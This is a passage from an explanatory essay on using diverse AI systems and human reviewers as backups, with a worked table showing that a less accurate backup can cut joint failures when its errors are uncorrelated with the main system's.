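People can also serve as backups, and they learn very differently from AI models. But a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may adopt it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. An operator can easily require reviewers to do the same, and can test whether it works by planting known faults and counting how many they catch. If reviewers never overrule a machine that is known to make mistakes, they probably aren't providing much protection.

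### When is a less accurate backup better?

Requiring diversity can mean choosing a worse system. If the best driving model fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the next best on one in 200, putting the second one in a car may be reckless, depending on what it is used for.

When it serves as a backup, its overall accuracy matters much less than its accuracy on the occasions when the main system fails. Suppose that the main system fails 1,000 times in a million occasions, and that an operator can choose among four backups:

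| Backup | Its own failures per million | Share of the main system's failures on which it also fails | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar system, equally accurate | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Different system, less accurate | 5,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Supposedly different system, less accurate | 5,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Independent system, far less accurate | 100,000 | 10% | 100 |

The second backup fails five times as often as the first but reduces joint failures by 80%. The last backup is 100 times less reliable than the first but gives the same protection, because its failures are unrelated to the main system's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* similarly argues that a method that fails more often can deserve more research effort than a reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

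The third backup is the most worrying because it tends to fail on the same hard cases as the main system, which triples the joint failures. It has a different name and perhaps a different supplier, but its overall accuracy looks the same as the second backup's. Only a test on the cases where the main system fails would reveal the difference between the two backups.

A less accurate backup can also do harm when the main system is working. If a car brakes whenever either of two systems detects an obstacle, it will fail to brake for a pedestrian only if both systems miss them, but a false alarm from either will make it brake. A backup with many false alarms could cause rear-end collisions. Majority voting has a related weakness, since two poor systems can outvote a good one.

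Money spent on a second system could instead have improved the first. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that in the known experiments, diverse programs together were on average more reliable than a single version. But in one of the recent experiments with AI programmers, the better model of the strongest pair did slightly better alone than the pair did together. Diversity is easier to justify when further work on the main system no longer uncovers faults, or when nobody can test that system enough to show that it is safe by itself.

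The case for diversity is weakest when systems run in parallel and neither protects the other. Suppose that two taxi companies both run the best driving model, and each car fails on one occasion in 1,000. If a regulator made one company switch to a model that fails on one in 200, that company's passengers would face five times as many failures. If the fleets were the same size, failures across the city would triple. The switch could prevent every taxi from stopping at once, but that benefit would have to outweigh the additional failures on ordinary days. A better approach would be to let both companies use the best model, but make them install updates at different times and require each car to have an independent way to stop safely.
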